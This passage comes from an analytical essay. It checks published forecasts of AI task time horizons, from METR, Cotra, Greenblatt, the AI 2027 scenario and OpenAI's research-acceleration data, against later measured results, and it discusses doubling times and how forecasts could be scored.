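In March 2025, METR's first report estimated a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, this predicts 144 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR measured 289 minutes on the same suite. The forecast was half the measured value but within the measurement's range of 110 to 1,268 minutes. A straight line in minutes from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have predicted 66 minutes, below the whole range. The result counted against linear growth in minutes since 2019 but couldn't exclude the seven-month doubling.

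Opus 4.6 was a bigger problem for the rule. On the January suite, the same rule predicts about 3.1 hours for Opus 4.6, below the 5.3 hours at the bottom of the model's range. Growth was faster than METR had forecast, which is compatible with a faster exponential, a curve steeper than any exponential, or an S-curve far below its ceiling, but not with the nearby ceiling that Ge and colleagues had fitted.

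*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that METR's trend implied AI would handle month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. This forecast is still open, but its success would hardly distinguish one exponential from another. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6, so any doubling time between about 3 and 19 months would put the crossing date in those years. Success could exclude the straight line from GPT-5, which would take until 2035 to reach a month.

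### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she gave a median of 24 because she thought recent progress might be faster than that trend. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The last column of the table shows the doubling time that each number requires.

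| Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | Horizon | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| January, 20th percentile | About 15 hours | 8.3 months |
| January, median | 24 hours | 5.8 months |
| January, 80th percentile | About 40 hours | 4.4 months |
| March | Over 100 hours | Under 3.1 months |

She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and her revision also relied on Opus 4.6's results on 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

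The reported November figure for models such as GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, already matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast. Astra came out in September, and if its successors keep to the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December will reach about 85 hours. Her March guess would then be a little high, but much closer than her January median. However, she was forecasting results on tasks like those in the old suite, not the more open-ended tasks in the new one, so neither forecast has been fairly tested yet.

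The same figure, a working week, allows a provisional check on whether the trend is exponential or linear. For Astra's release date, a four-month doubling from Opus 4.6 predicts 40 hours, and the straight line from GPT-5 through Opus 4.6 predicts 22. The figure matches the exponential but is within a factor of 2 of the line. It is stronger evidence against the straight line through GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which predicts 10 hours and which anyone could have drawn when Cotra made her first forecast.

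A forecast failed more strikingly for models that must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median estimate of 2028 for when the 50% horizon under this restriction would exceed 7 minutes, and forecast 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes exceeds the level forecast for 2028, and Astra reached it only months after the data ended. This is evidence against the fitted trend, but one model isn't enough to show whether growth became faster or jumped once. Astra also solved nearly all the tasks, which makes its horizon hard to estimate.

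Forecasters have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps. This is good evidence against the very fast scenario, but not quite conclusive, because GPT-5's range on METR's later suite extends to exactly eight hours.

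Some forecasts predict a change in the trend. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts) makes up a sizable share of companies' computing costs. The November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is still about tenfold growth a year, so it shows no sign of the slowdown. The forecast period runs to the end of 2027, but the forecast can't be scored without a numerical threshold, such as growth below fivefold over twelve months on the same tasks.

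A forecast of the size of a speed-up is harder to score than a forecast of when a threshold will be crossed. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI. If AI caused just over half of it, its contribution would be about 1.5 times, still more than Greenblatt expected. But the 1.9 is meaningful only if Anthropic's index has equal intervals, which a threshold doesn't require.

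### AI 2027 and real research work

AI 2027, AI Futures' 2025 scenario of very fast progress, shows how much the verdict on a forecast can depend on the quantity measured. In a LessWrong discussion started by tdko after GPT-5's release, one commenter noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, so the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year. METR measured only 42 minutes for what was apparently Opus 4.5. Another commenter noted that the scenario required 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. These results count against the scenario's curve but don't rule out faster-than-exponential growth that takes off later.

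In November 2026, thezvi judged METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In the same month, Naam argued that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Both could be right, because thezvi compared the speed of AI research and Naam compared the length of tasks. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 warned of a significant gap between benchmark times and real ones.

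Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend also depends on which success rate we look at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks in March and October 2026. We can draw METR's type of success curve through the two results for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric middle of each range):

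| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October agrees with the 16 minutes that Naam calculates by another method. It grew slowly, as he says, while the 50% horizon grew at close to METR's pace. The 50% horizon's doubling time fits joelbkr's prediction that different AI abilities double every three to seven months even when their current levels are far apart, but the 80% horizon's doesn't. These doubling times are rough, because both horizons are extrapolated from only two results a month and fall outside or near the edge of the range that the data cover.

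OpenAI's data are not a frozen test either, because researchers can give agents different work as the agents improve. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from writing this code to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by about 5 percentage points even if the agents had not improved. To test forecasts with such records, OpenAI could set aside a fixed sample of past tasks, publish each curve's prediction for it, and run every new model on the same sample.
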